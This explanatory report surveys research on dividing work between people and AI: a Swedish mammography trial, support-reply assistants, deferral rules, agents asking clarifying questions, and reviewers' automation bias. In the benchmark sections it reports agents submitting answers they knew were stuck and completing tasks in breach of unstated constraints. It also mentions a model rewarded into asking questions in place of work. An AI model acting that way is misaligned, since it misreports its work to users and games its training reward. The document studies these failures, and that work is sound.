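The strongest real-world test of dividing work between people and AI is MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening. Normally two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial, an AI program first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, who still made the decisions.

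*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of the trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to screening by the usual two readers. The trial mainly tested whether AI support would lead to more interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and that are found between screening rounds or within two years of the last one.

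| | AI-supported | Two readers |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it correctly cleared. The interval-cancer rate with AI support was 0.88 times the usual rate (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher than usual. The whole confidence interval is below that limit, so they could conclude that AI support was not unacceptably worse on this measure, but not that it was better.

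The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, according to the trial results that Sánchez summarises. Almost all of the saving comes from the sorting rule. If one examination in ten scores 10, 100 examinations need 110 readings instead of 200, a reduction of 45%.

The higher sensitivity may partly reflect overdiagnosis, which means finding cancers that would never have harmed the woman. With about 53,000 women in each group, the rates work out to roughly 75 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other extra cancers might have appeared later, but some might have been overdiagnosed, which would raise the measured sensitivity without helping anyone. Sánchez points out that the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths.

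MASAI also doesn't demonstrate synergy, because it compared radiologists with and without AI support and had no group that relied on the AI alone. It also doesn't separate the effect of the AI's sorting from the effect of its marks on the images. It shows that one programme, with one AI system, could halve the number of human readings for most examinations, find more cancers, and keep interval cancers within the trial's preset limit.

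Each examination still had at least one human reader, with good reason, because the program doesn't give every cancer its top score. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* tested two versions of a commercial program on past screening records. Version 1.7, the one MASAI used, gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found. The other 12.9% got lower scores, so in MASAI they would have depended on a single reader. The newer version, 2.1, gave the top score to 93.5%. Both versions gave the top score to only about 45% of interval cancers, so the upgrade didn't help with cancers that the original readers had missed.

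The AI can instead be a third reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, an earlier study in which two radiologists read every examination without seeing the AI's results. If the AI's risk score exceeded a set level, the case went to a conference of radiologists even if neither reader had flagged it. Three readings worked better than the usual arrangement. Using the AI as a third reader keeps the radiologists' judgements independent of the AI's, but it adds a reading to the usual two, whereas MASAI removes one. A clinic short of radiologists might prefer MASAI's arrangement, and one that mainly wants to miss fewer cancers might prefer a third reader.

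### Suggesting replies to support staff

In customer support, the most common arrangement is for the AI to suggest replies while a person stays in charge of the conversation. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied this arrangement in *Generative AI at Work* (2025), using records from 5,172 support workers at one company. Workers with the assistant could use, change or ignore its suggestions. The company introduced it gradually, so the researchers could compare workers who already had it with workers who did not.

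With the assistant, workers solved 15% more problems per hour on average. Margondai and colleagues put the gain for novices at roughly 30% or more. The most experienced and skilled workers became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. The researchers suggest that the assistant passed on the best workers' habits to everyone else. If so, the best workers had little to gain from its suggestions.

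This fits the earlier comparison of errors repaired with correct work spoiled, except that here the AI is advising the person. A novice makes many errors that a suggestion can repair, while an expert makes so few that even an occasional poor suggestion can cancel the benefit. A company might therefore show suggestions to new staff all the time and to experienced staff only on request, though the study did not test this.

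The researchers measured augmentation in ordinary work with real customers, which few laboratory experiments can do. They did not measure how well the AI would have done alone, and it used an early language model that could not have done the job by itself. A company using a current model would need to know which conversations require a person at all, and it could not learn that from this study. The company in the study did not choose at random who got the assistant first, so the comparison is somewhat weaker than MASAI's.

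Other workplace experiments confirm that the benefit depends on the task and the worker. Margondai and colleagues cite one in which management consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster on work that suited the AI. On a task chosen to be just beyond its abilities, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer. In another experiment, 16 experienced programmers working on code they knew well took 19% longer when they could use AI tools from early 2025, yet believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Those tools are now out of date, but the misjudgement suggests that asking staff whether the AI helps can be an unreliable way to decide how to divide the work.

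### Giving each party the cases it handles better

A person can improve on the results of an AI that is more accurate overall if the two are good at different cases. Suppose a clerk gets 75 of 100 refund requests right and an AI gets 85 right. Of those requests, 80 are routine and 20 involve damaged goods. The AI gets 75 of the routine requests and 10 of the damaged-goods requests right, while the clerk gets 59 of the routine requests and 16 of the damaged-goods requests right.

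| Arrangement | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Clerk decides everything | 75 |
| AI decides everything | 85 |
| AI decides, clerk reviews everything | 83 |
| AI decides routine requests, clerk decides damaged goods | 91 |

The last arrangement produces synergy even though the clerk is weaker overall. She also decides 20 cases instead of checking 100. It works because someone can tell the two kinds of request apart in advance, perhaps from a box on the returns form. If 5 of the 20 damaged-goods requests go to the AI by mistake, the shop loses 1.5 correct decisions on average. An assistant can also hand over individual cases it has low confidence in, but then it has to recognise its own likely mistakes.

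The clerk may do better on damaged goods because she knows something the AI does not. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, turn this into a measurement. For a person working with an AI, the extra value of the person's judgement is

R(AI's decision and person's judgement) − R(AI's decision),

where R is the best average result that an ideal decision-maker could achieve with that information. If the difference is zero, the person's judgement contains nothing useful that the AI's decision does not already reflect, and no way of combining the two can help. If it is large, the person has something to contribute, though the pair may still fail to use it.

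Suppose the AI refuses 10 requests because they came too late, but 4 of them concern a product that the manufacturer recalled that morning. A clerk who has heard about the recall can correct those 4 decisions, but one who sees only the AI's summary can't, however carefully she reads it. If the shop also told the AI about the recall, the clerk would lose her advantage. Any division of work based on what people know will therefore need revising as companies connect their assistants to more of their records.

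In an online experiment, Guo and colleagues found that people improved more with an AI that had more information to add to their own. A company choosing an assistant to work with its staff may therefore do better with one that is good at what the staff find hard than with the one that has the highest overall score.

To find out whether its own arrangement works, a company needs to compare how well its staff do alone, how well the AI does alone, and how well they do together on the same kind of case. Many companies will have only the last figure. They can get the other two from past cases with known outcomes, but they need a lot of them. In the example with 6 repairs and 8 spoiled answers, the 2-point loss could easily be chance. At the same rates, a company would need about 1,400 cases for the loss to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously.

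Ferrario and colleagues object that synergy is too narrow a goal, because a weak person and a weak AI can achieve it and still do badly. Synergy also doesn't account for the resources, such as time, that collaboration uses. In the trial of management decisions, the two extra minutes per case would add up to about 33 hours of physicians' time over 1,000 cases. Whether a 6.5-point gain on a scoring scale is worth that time depends on what the points mean for patients.

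Counting correct decisions also treats every error alike. Suppose the 6 errors the reviewer corrected would each have cost the shop £500, and the 8 correct decisions she overturned each cost it £20. She has lowered accuracy from 85% to 83% but saved the shop £2,840. Removing her because of the accuracy figure would be a mistake. The shop could instead have her check only the large payments, where her corrections save the most money and she has fewer correct decisions to overturn.

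## When should an assistant ask for help?

A shop can send every damaged-goods claim to a clerk because the returns form has a box for damage. Some of the remaining claims are harder than others, but the form doesn't show which. If the assistant can estimate its own chance of being wrong, it can identify the hard claims and hand them to a person, which researchers call deferral.

### The handover rule

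Handing over a case has its own costs. The person spends time on it, and she sometimes gets it wrong. Suppose the assistant would get a case wrong with probability p and the person with probability h, while an error costs E and a review costs R. Leaving the case with the assistant costs pE on average, and handing it over costs R + hE. The assistant should therefore hand it over when

pE > R + hE, or equivalently p > h + R/E.

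Suppose an error costs $200, a review costs $10 and the reviewer errs 2% of the time. The assistant should then ask for help when its own chance of error is above 0.02 + 10/200 = 7%. At 7%, keeping the case and handing it over both cost $14 on average. At 20%, keeping it costs $40 on average, while handing it over still costs $14.

| Change to the example | Hand over when the assistant's chance of error exceeds |
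|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| An error costs $2,000 | 2.5% |
| An error costs $20 | 52% |
| An error costs $10 | Never (the formula gives 102%) |
| A review costs $20 | 12% |
| The person errs 10% of the time | 15% |

The rule doesn't include the assistant's overall accuracy. A better assistant has fewer cases above the threshold, but the threshold stays the same. If the assistant is less likely than the person to get a particular case wrong, it should handle that case itself, even when review is free.

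### From the reject option to learning to defer

The rule is much older than language models. C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters, showed in papers of 1957 and 1970 when such a machine should decline to name a character. His reject option puts a fixed price on declining. The machine declines when

1 − (probability of its best answer) > t,

where t is the price of declining divided by the price of an error. In the example, a handover costs $14 and an error $200, so t is 7%.

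A fixed price for handing over a case assumes that the person is equally reliable on every case. An assistant might have a 15% chance of error on each of two claims, one about a cracked vase and the other dependent on a warranty written in Polish. The clerk's chance of error is 1% on the vase but 20% on the warranty, because she doesn't read Polish. The expected cost of keeping either claim is $30, while handing it over costs $12 for the vase and $50 for the warranty. Chow's rule, using her average error rate of 2%, would give her both claims, even though keeping the warranty claim would cost less.

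Learning to defer fixes this by also estimating where the person is likely to be wrong. David Madras and colleagues introduced the approach in *Predict Responsibly* (2017) and tested it with three types of decision-maker. The model that had learned to defer was more accurate than one with an ordinary reject option, whatever share of cases the models passed to the decision-maker. The best versions also beat both the decision-maker alone and a model that decided every case, which is synergy in the sense used in the previous section.

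In 2020 Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag made the training simpler. Their model treats "hand over" as one more possible answer, alongside the ordinary ones. For each past case with a known right answer y, training minimises

−log q(y) − [1 if the person was right, otherwise 0] × log q(hand over),

where q is the probability the model gives to each answer. The second term makes handing over more probable only on the kinds of case the person gets right. They proved that with enough data and a flexible enough model, this leads to the best possible division of cases between the two. (This version leaves out the cost of the review.)

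The method needs records of the person's decisions on cases where somebody later established the right answer. An approval log isn't enough, because errors the person missed appear in it as successes. The estimates describe a particular person or team, so they become less useful when staff change.

### Confidence that separates right from wrong

The rule depends on the true chance of error in each case, but the assistant has only its own confidence to go on. Confidence is well calibrated if it matches the success rate, so that answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. An overconfident assistant might report a 3% chance of error on cases it gets wrong 12% of the time. It would handle all of these cases itself, at an average cost of $24 each instead of $14.

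Calibration isn't enough, though. Suppose two assistants each get 85 of 100 cases right. The first reports a 15% chance of error on every case. The second reports about 1% on 75 cases, where it makes 1 error, and 56% on the other 25, where it makes 14. Both are perfectly calibrated. Under the 7% rule, the first hands over all 100 cases, which costs $1,400. The second hands over 25 cases for $350 and makes one $200 error on the rest, for a total of $550.

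Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call this second quality metacognitive sensitivity. They measure it with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 means the scores are no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, and 1 means they separate them completely. Developers can often fix calibration after training by rescaling the scores. Rescaling doesn't change how the answers rank, so improving sensitivity usually requires changing the model or its training.

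To test whether sensitivity helps people, Li and Steyvers showed 110 participants three-second animations of coloured dots and asked which of four colours was the most common. Participants answered, saw an AI's answer and confidence, and could then change their answers. Each person did 100 rounds with one of five AIs.

| AI's accuracy | AI's sensitivity (AUC) | People before advice | People after advice |
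|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

Among the four equally accurate AIs, people did better the more sharply the AI's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones. The last AI was right much less often than the others but still helped people more than the three whose confidence was a worse guide to whether their answers were right. With the first AI, people were about as accurate as the AI itself, presumably because they couldn't tell when to overrule it.

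People didn't get the full benefit of the fourth AI. Someone who followed it whenever it was right and her own judgement otherwise would have scored about 84% (0.66 + 0.34 × 0.53, assuming that she did as well as usual on the cases the AI got wrong). The participants also learned the right answer after every round, so they could judge how reliable the AI's confidence was. A person reviewing refunds rarely gets that feedback. The participants also chose whom to trust, whereas in deferral the assistant chooses, though both choices depend on the same signal.

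Getting a usable confidence score from a language model is still an open problem. Li and Steyvers mention two approaches: reading the probabilities the model gives to its tokens, and asking it the same question several times to see how much the answers vary. In their comparison of 102 variants of older open models on a reading test, more accurate models generally had more informative confidence, but there were exceptions, so a company can't infer how informative a model's confidence is from its accuracy, or the reverse.

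### Busy reviewers and unfamiliar cases

The rule applies to one case at a time and ignores the reviewer's workload. If a case with a 10% chance of error costs $20 to keep and $14 to hand over, the assistant should send it to the reviewer. But if hundreds of such cases arrive and the rush raises her error rate from 2% to 8%, each handover costs $26. An assistant that applies the rule to each case separately will still hand them all over, losing $6 per case compared with keeping them.

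When reviews are limited, the assistant should rank cases by expected saving, (p − h)E − R, and hand over those at the top. This is equivalent to putting a higher price on the reviewer's time when she is busy. If she reviews cases in order of arrival instead, she may spend her day on ones that save $1 each.

Unfamiliar cases are harder because the estimates of both p and h come from earlier cases. An assistant that has no information about this morning's product recall will confidently refuse a late return of the recalled product, because it has correctly refused thousands of late returns. A separate check that sends anything unlike past cases to a person would catch a strange new product, but it would miss this return, which looks like the others. A person who checks a few confident decisions at random might notice the problem, whereas a lower threshold would probably miss it.

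### Questions in the middle of a task

When an assistant defers, a person takes over the decision. An assistant can also ask the person for one piece of information and keep working. For example, if a manager requests a quarterly report, the assistant may need to ask whether she means calendar or fiscal quarters before writing it.

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* distinguishes gaps that an agent can fill by looking something up from questions of preference or intent that only the user can answer. An agent loses most of the independence that makes it useful if it stops at every gap, but it may do the wrong job if it never stops. A test similar to the handover rule applies here: a question is worth asking when the answer is expected to prevent more harm from a wrong guess than the interruption causes in disruption.

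Timing matters much more for a question than for a deferral, because the agent may already have acted on a guess. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) propose a bound on the value of a late answer in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*. If V is the value of an answer at the start, and C is the share of the agent's actions so far that depended on the missing information, the answer is now worth at most V(1 − C). For example, an agent that has based 60% of its actions on a guess can recover at most 40% of the value. This is a modelling assumption, since an agent with enough time could start again and recover more.

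To measure the effect, the researchers removed a detail from a task's instructions and supplied it at a chosen point, without waiting for the agent to ask. The table shows how often agents succeeded at least once in three attempts on a set of tool-using tasks.

| When the agent got the detail | Missing goal | Missing data source |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
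| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

An answer about the goal that came 30% of the way through a task had lost about three quarters of its benefit. These tasks took only 6 to 20 actions, so "10% of the way through" means after one or two actions. An agent that is unsure what it should produce therefore has to ask almost immediately. If it is missing a data source, it can look for it on its own for a while and may find it.

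For at least one kind of gap, the paper's results don't support its abstract's claim that an answer after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than no answer. On coding tasks with a missing constraint, agents succeeded 56% of the time without the answer and 68% of the time when it arrived at the 90% point. Each kind of gap in the tool-using set had only 5 to 28 combinations of task and model, so the general pattern is more trustworthy than any one figure.

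### How well agents ask

The same researchers then let three models decide when to ask, in 300 sessions with incomplete instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 asked a question in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier", which seems harsh because all its tasks had something missing. All three models asked about the goal too late or not at all.

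In *DeskCraft*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) compared asking with other ways of working with a person. They tested 18 agents on 538 tasks in ordinary desktop software, such as spreadsheets, image editors and video editors. In 386 tasks, the agent received all its instructions at the start. In the other 152, a simulated user added something later: after the agent said it had finished, after a set number of steps, or only when the agent asked.

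| Model | All instructions at the start | Interactive tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 31.6% | 27.6% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 33.8% | 25.7% |

On the interactive tasks, both models did best when the user reviewed the result and said what to correct. They did worse when the user interrupted them partway with a change, because they had to revise their plan while keeping track of the work already done. They did worst on tasks that required them to ask the user questions. The software gave Kimi-K2.6 an explicit instruction to call the user if a request was ambiguous or lacked details, but Wang and colleagues found that agents usually committed to their first guess.

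The ranking is based on 17 correction tasks, 21 interruption tasks and 32 clarification tasks, so one correction task can change that group's result by about 6 percentage points. The groups also contained different tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. But the order makes sense, because a user who corrects a result has already found the problem and described the fix, while an agent that asks for clarification must first detect that something is missing.

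Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) designed *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* to test whether agents know when to ask for help. They put three to five gaps in each of 300 programming and database tasks, such as a missing value, an ambiguous term or two conflicting instructions. In one database task, the agent has to count "quick" pit stops, but nothing defines "quick". They kept only tasks that agents could almost never pass without help, then gave the agents a tool for asking a simulated colleague questions.

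The researchers score the questions in two ways. Recall is the share of gaps that the agent's questions resolve, and precision is the share of its questions that concern a real gap. Their combined measure, Ask-F1, is

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

An agent that finds 80% of the gaps by asking 50 questions has a precision of 8% and scores only 14.5%. The next table gives the results for the database tasks, where success means at least one pass in three attempts.

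| Model | Success with full information | Success when it had to ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% |

Success on the programming tasks fell from 67–85% to 1–9%. Finding most of the gaps doesn't help much when every gap matters. An agent with a 61% chance of finding each of four gaps finds all four only about 14% of the time in a single attempt.

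Noticing a gap and acting on it were separate skills. The GPT models mostly failed to notice and carried on confidently from a wrong belief. Claude Opus 4.6 often noticed, but in 45% of what Trinh and colleagues class as alignment failures, it recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway.

This benchmark is stricter than most workplaces. The simulated colleague answered only questions that targeted one of the planted gaps and replied "irrelevant question" to everything else, whereas a real colleague might guess what the agent meant. The benchmark also has no tasks where a sensible guess would have been fine. The low scores therefore show how agents perform when they must ask, but don't indicate how often they need to.

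An agent can't ask every necessary question at the start, because most gaps become visible only during the work. When Claude Opus 4.6 had only the task description and couldn't look at the database, its recall fell from 61% to 11%. Together with the timing results, this suggests that an agent should settle what it is supposed to produce before it begins, and ask about details when it runs into them.

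Training can make an assistant better at asking for help. Trinh and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3 32B, with a reward of 0.3 for each relevant question and −0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, plus a final reward for the share of gaps it found. Both its questions and its success rate improved on new tasks, and training on database work also helped with programming. With these rewards, a question earns a positive reward on average if it has more than a 25% chance of being relevant. A firm whose experts are expensive to interrupt would want a larger penalty. The reward must also penalize unnecessary questions, or the model may learn to ask questions instead of doing the work, as Cursor's Composer did.

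### Rules the assistant has never heard of

An agent can lack information and still have no reason to stop. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models in four harnesses on 48 tasks whose goal, context or constraints had been made ambiguous or removed. A harness is the software that gives a model its context and runs its tools.

With an unclear goal, agents completed 57 percentage points fewer tasks than with full instructions. With unclear constraints they completed nearly as many as before, only 2 points fewer, but the share of runs that respected the constraints fell by 73 points. The work got done, in other words, by means the user would have forbidden. (The evaluators held agents to rules that the instructions sometimes left out altogether. That is unfair to the agent, but a new employee can be in the same position.)

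No one answered the agents' questions in these tests, so Huang and colleagues estimated the value of an answer. For each run in which an agent asked a question, they substituted the same agent's average result with full instructions. By this estimate, answers would help agents complete much of their unfinished work but would not prevent most of the constraint violations. An agent that is missing a goal gets stuck, which gives it a reason to ask. But a refund agent that hasn't been told sale items are excluded will refund them without any difficulty. Firms therefore can't rely on agents' questions to reveal such rules, and need to write them down or have the software block the action.

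How often assistants asked for help also varied more between harnesses than between models. A company that tests a model in one product can't assume it will ask as often in another.

### What usage data can and can't show

Agents in daily use seem to ask for help quite readily. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

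| Reason Claude Code stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Claude stops more often as tasks get more complex, which Anthropic takes as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. Anthropic also warns that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions, and that features of the product may affect how often it stops. The AM-Bench comparison of harnesses makes an effect of the product more plausible. Claude classified the sessions and its reasons for stopping, and Anthropic could not read the underlying conversations to check the classifications.

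These figures don't contradict the benchmarks, because the two count different things. Anthropic counted the questions Claude Code asked, but had no count of the questions it should have asked. The benchmarks have that count because their designers planted the gaps. Suppose an agent does 1,000 tasks, 200 of which lack something essential. It asks one question in each of 160 tasks, and 60 of those questions concern a real gap. A user would find that it asks fairly often, but it has missed 140 of the 200 gaps and asked 100 unnecessary questions.

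The same doubt applies to the increase in questions with task complexity. If complex tasks contain five times as many gaps as simple ones and the agent asks twice as many questions, it may be missing a larger share of the gaps. Claude Code is also used in a different setting from the benchmarks. The benchmarks mainly test the ability to clarify vague requests, but only 13% of Claude Code's stops were for that purpose. Claude Code's users are mostly programmers who are present to answer and may have learned to give complete instructions.

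A company can check how well its assistant asks for help by having someone who knows the work review a random sample of finished tasks for details missing from the instructions. For each missing detail, the reviewer would note whether the assistant asked about it, how far into the task it was when it asked, and whether the answer changed the result. The sample has to include tasks in which the assistant asked nothing, since those are the most likely to contain questions it should have asked.

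## Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

An assistant that doesn't know it has made a mistake won't ask for help with it, so someone else has to find the mistake. The plan to give an assistant more freedom step by step depends on reviewers usually finding such mistakes. In experiments, reviewers catch some errors but miss a large share, and there are good reasons to expect them to do worse when errors are rare.

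### Looking for rare faults

Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 refund decisions and gets 10 wrong. A reviewer checks them all, catches 60% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the correct decisions. She finds 6 errors, misses 4 and raises about 50 false alarms (5% of 990). Only about one in nine of her flags is correct.

The next table keeps her ability the same and changes only the assistant.

| Faults in 1,000 decisions | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Flags that are right |
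|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 40 | 45 | 57% |
| 10 | 6 | 4 | 50 | 11% |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 50 | 1% |

As the assistant improves, fewer faults get through and the shop is better off, but the review achieves less. With the worst assistant, the reviewer stops 60 faults and raises 45 false alarms. With the best, she stops less than one fault on average and raises 50 false alarms, which someone still has to look into. For half her flags to be right when there are 10 faults, she would have to cut her false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.6%.

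The table also assumes that she stays equally alert when faults are rarer, which is optimistic. If she reviews 50 decisions a day, she would encounter a fault every two working days at a rate of 10 in 1,000, but only about one a month at 1 in 1,000. If her suspicions are nearly always wrong, she has a sensible reason to voice fewer of them.

When faults are rare, it is also hard to measure how well a reviewer catches them. If she catches 6 out of 10 faults, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%, and a real workplace wouldn't know that there had been 10.

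### How attentive people come to miss errors

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and other automated systems, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that engineers automate a job because the machine does it better than a person, then ask a person to check the machine's work. They also expect that person to take over when the machine fails, although the automation has left little chance to practise. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not stay attentive for more than about half an hour when watching for something that rarely happened. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

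Bainbridge's operator may miss a fault because her attention has drifted, whereas someone with automation bias may look at a wrong answer and accept it because a machine produced it. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who attributed both complacency and automation bias to how people allocate their attention. A person who expects the machine to be right puts her effort into other things.

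People's estimates tend to move towards the first figure they see. This effect, called anchoring, doesn't depend on trusting machines. If the assistant proposes £80 for a cracked vase, a clerk who would have said £50 on her own may settle on £70. A colleague's guess of £80 could have the same effect.

Approval fatigue sets in when an agent asks for approval many times. Mitchell and colleagues describe users who repeatedly approve an agent's requests so that it can continue, and stop paying close attention to what they are approving. After dozens of requests, a reviewer may not read them at all.

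These causes look identical in an approval log, since each ends with a person accepting an error, but they need different remedies. Hiding the assistant's figure until the clerk has written down her own should reduce anchoring, but it adds work for a clerk who is already tired. Sending her fewer requests should reduce fatigue, but a fluent wrong answer will still be just as convincing.

### Checking an agent's work

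Magentic-UI, a Microsoft interface for watching and steering an agent as it uses the web, shows a record of the agent's steps with screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find errors with such records. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

One task in the first study was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six attempts the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those participants noticed, and none of the three reached the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

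The researchers then tried out three ways to summarise the record. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps, and 65% of the time with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart makes the process easy to follow, but the process can be sensible while one step goes wrong. (Each summary came with different tasks, so some of the gap may reflect their difficulty.)

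For the third study, the researchers built an interface around the list of requirements and assumptions, with links to the relevant screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four outputs with the ordinary record and four with the new interface. Half of the outputs were wrong. The counts in this table are calculated from the researchers' published averages.

| | Ordinary record | New interface |
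|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct outputs accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Overall accuracy | 73% | 77% |
| Average time to catch an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new interface helped people find errors faster, but it did not help them find more errors. The small rise in accuracy came entirely from two fewer false alarms. People who missed an error also became more confident, although with so few participants the 95% interval for this effect only just excludes zero. One possible reason is that the interface repeated the agent's claims. If the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the participant saw a green tick beside it.

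A catch rate of 54% may be too high an estimate for ordinary office work. Half of the outputs were wrong, the participants knew their job was to judge them, and many redid the task in a browser. Several said they wouldn't take that much trouble in everyday life.

### When professionals get wrong advice

Experienced reviewers catch more of the machine's mistakes, but they still miss many. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were always right, which gave the system credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

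Training in the weaknesses of AI didn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training, which included how to evaluate an AI's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. The researchers randomly gave half of the doctors unaltered ChatGPT recommendations and the other half recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases. Doctors were free to ignore the advice, and about 70% consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician.

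The doctors with unaltered advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 8.3 to 19.7. That difference is averaged over all the cases, including three in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the errors lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points.

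The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether bad advice left doctors worse off than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals that made this comparison and found that wrong recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below the professionals' own baseline. The same review notes that people defer more when an answer is harder to check independently.

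Many assistants now cite sources to make checking easier. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested whether doctors can use citations to tell good advice from bad. Forty-six dermatology physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw an AI's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

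The doctors were selective about accepting the AI's answers. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer in 31 of 48 cases, but how often they did so depended heavily on the citations.

| | Doctor thought a source supported the AI | Doctor thought no source did |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, doctor first wrong: switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
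| AI wrong, doctor first right: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

It is reasonable to trust an answer more when a source supports it. On questions that three doctors had rated, the AI was right 93% of the time when a majority thought at least one source supported its answer, and 66% of the time otherwise. But the same habit also leads doctors to accept wrong answers that come with plausible sources. The bottom row contains only 48 decisions. The researchers also didn't assign the supportive sources at random, so a doctor already inclined to accept the AI's answer may have been quicker to see support for it.

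These experiments mostly measure what happens after the machine makes an error. They don't show how often such errors harm anyone, because the researchers often made errors common on purpose. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial of AI support for lung pathology in which the AI was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 observations. In 12 observations, a pathologist made a diagnosis worse by adopting the AI's error. An accurate system can therefore do little damage even with fallible reviewers, as long as its few errors aren't catastrophic.

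### Colonoscopy after three months with AI

A reviewer also needs to be able to do the work she is judging, and she may lose that ability if a machine does most of it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI programs can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked at how doctors who regularly used such programs performed without them.

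Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations of 1,443 patients done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the centres introduced AI and the three months after. The share of examinations in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, according to HMP Global Learning Network. The odds of finding an adenoma were also lower after exposure to AI in an analysis that included the patient's age and sex.

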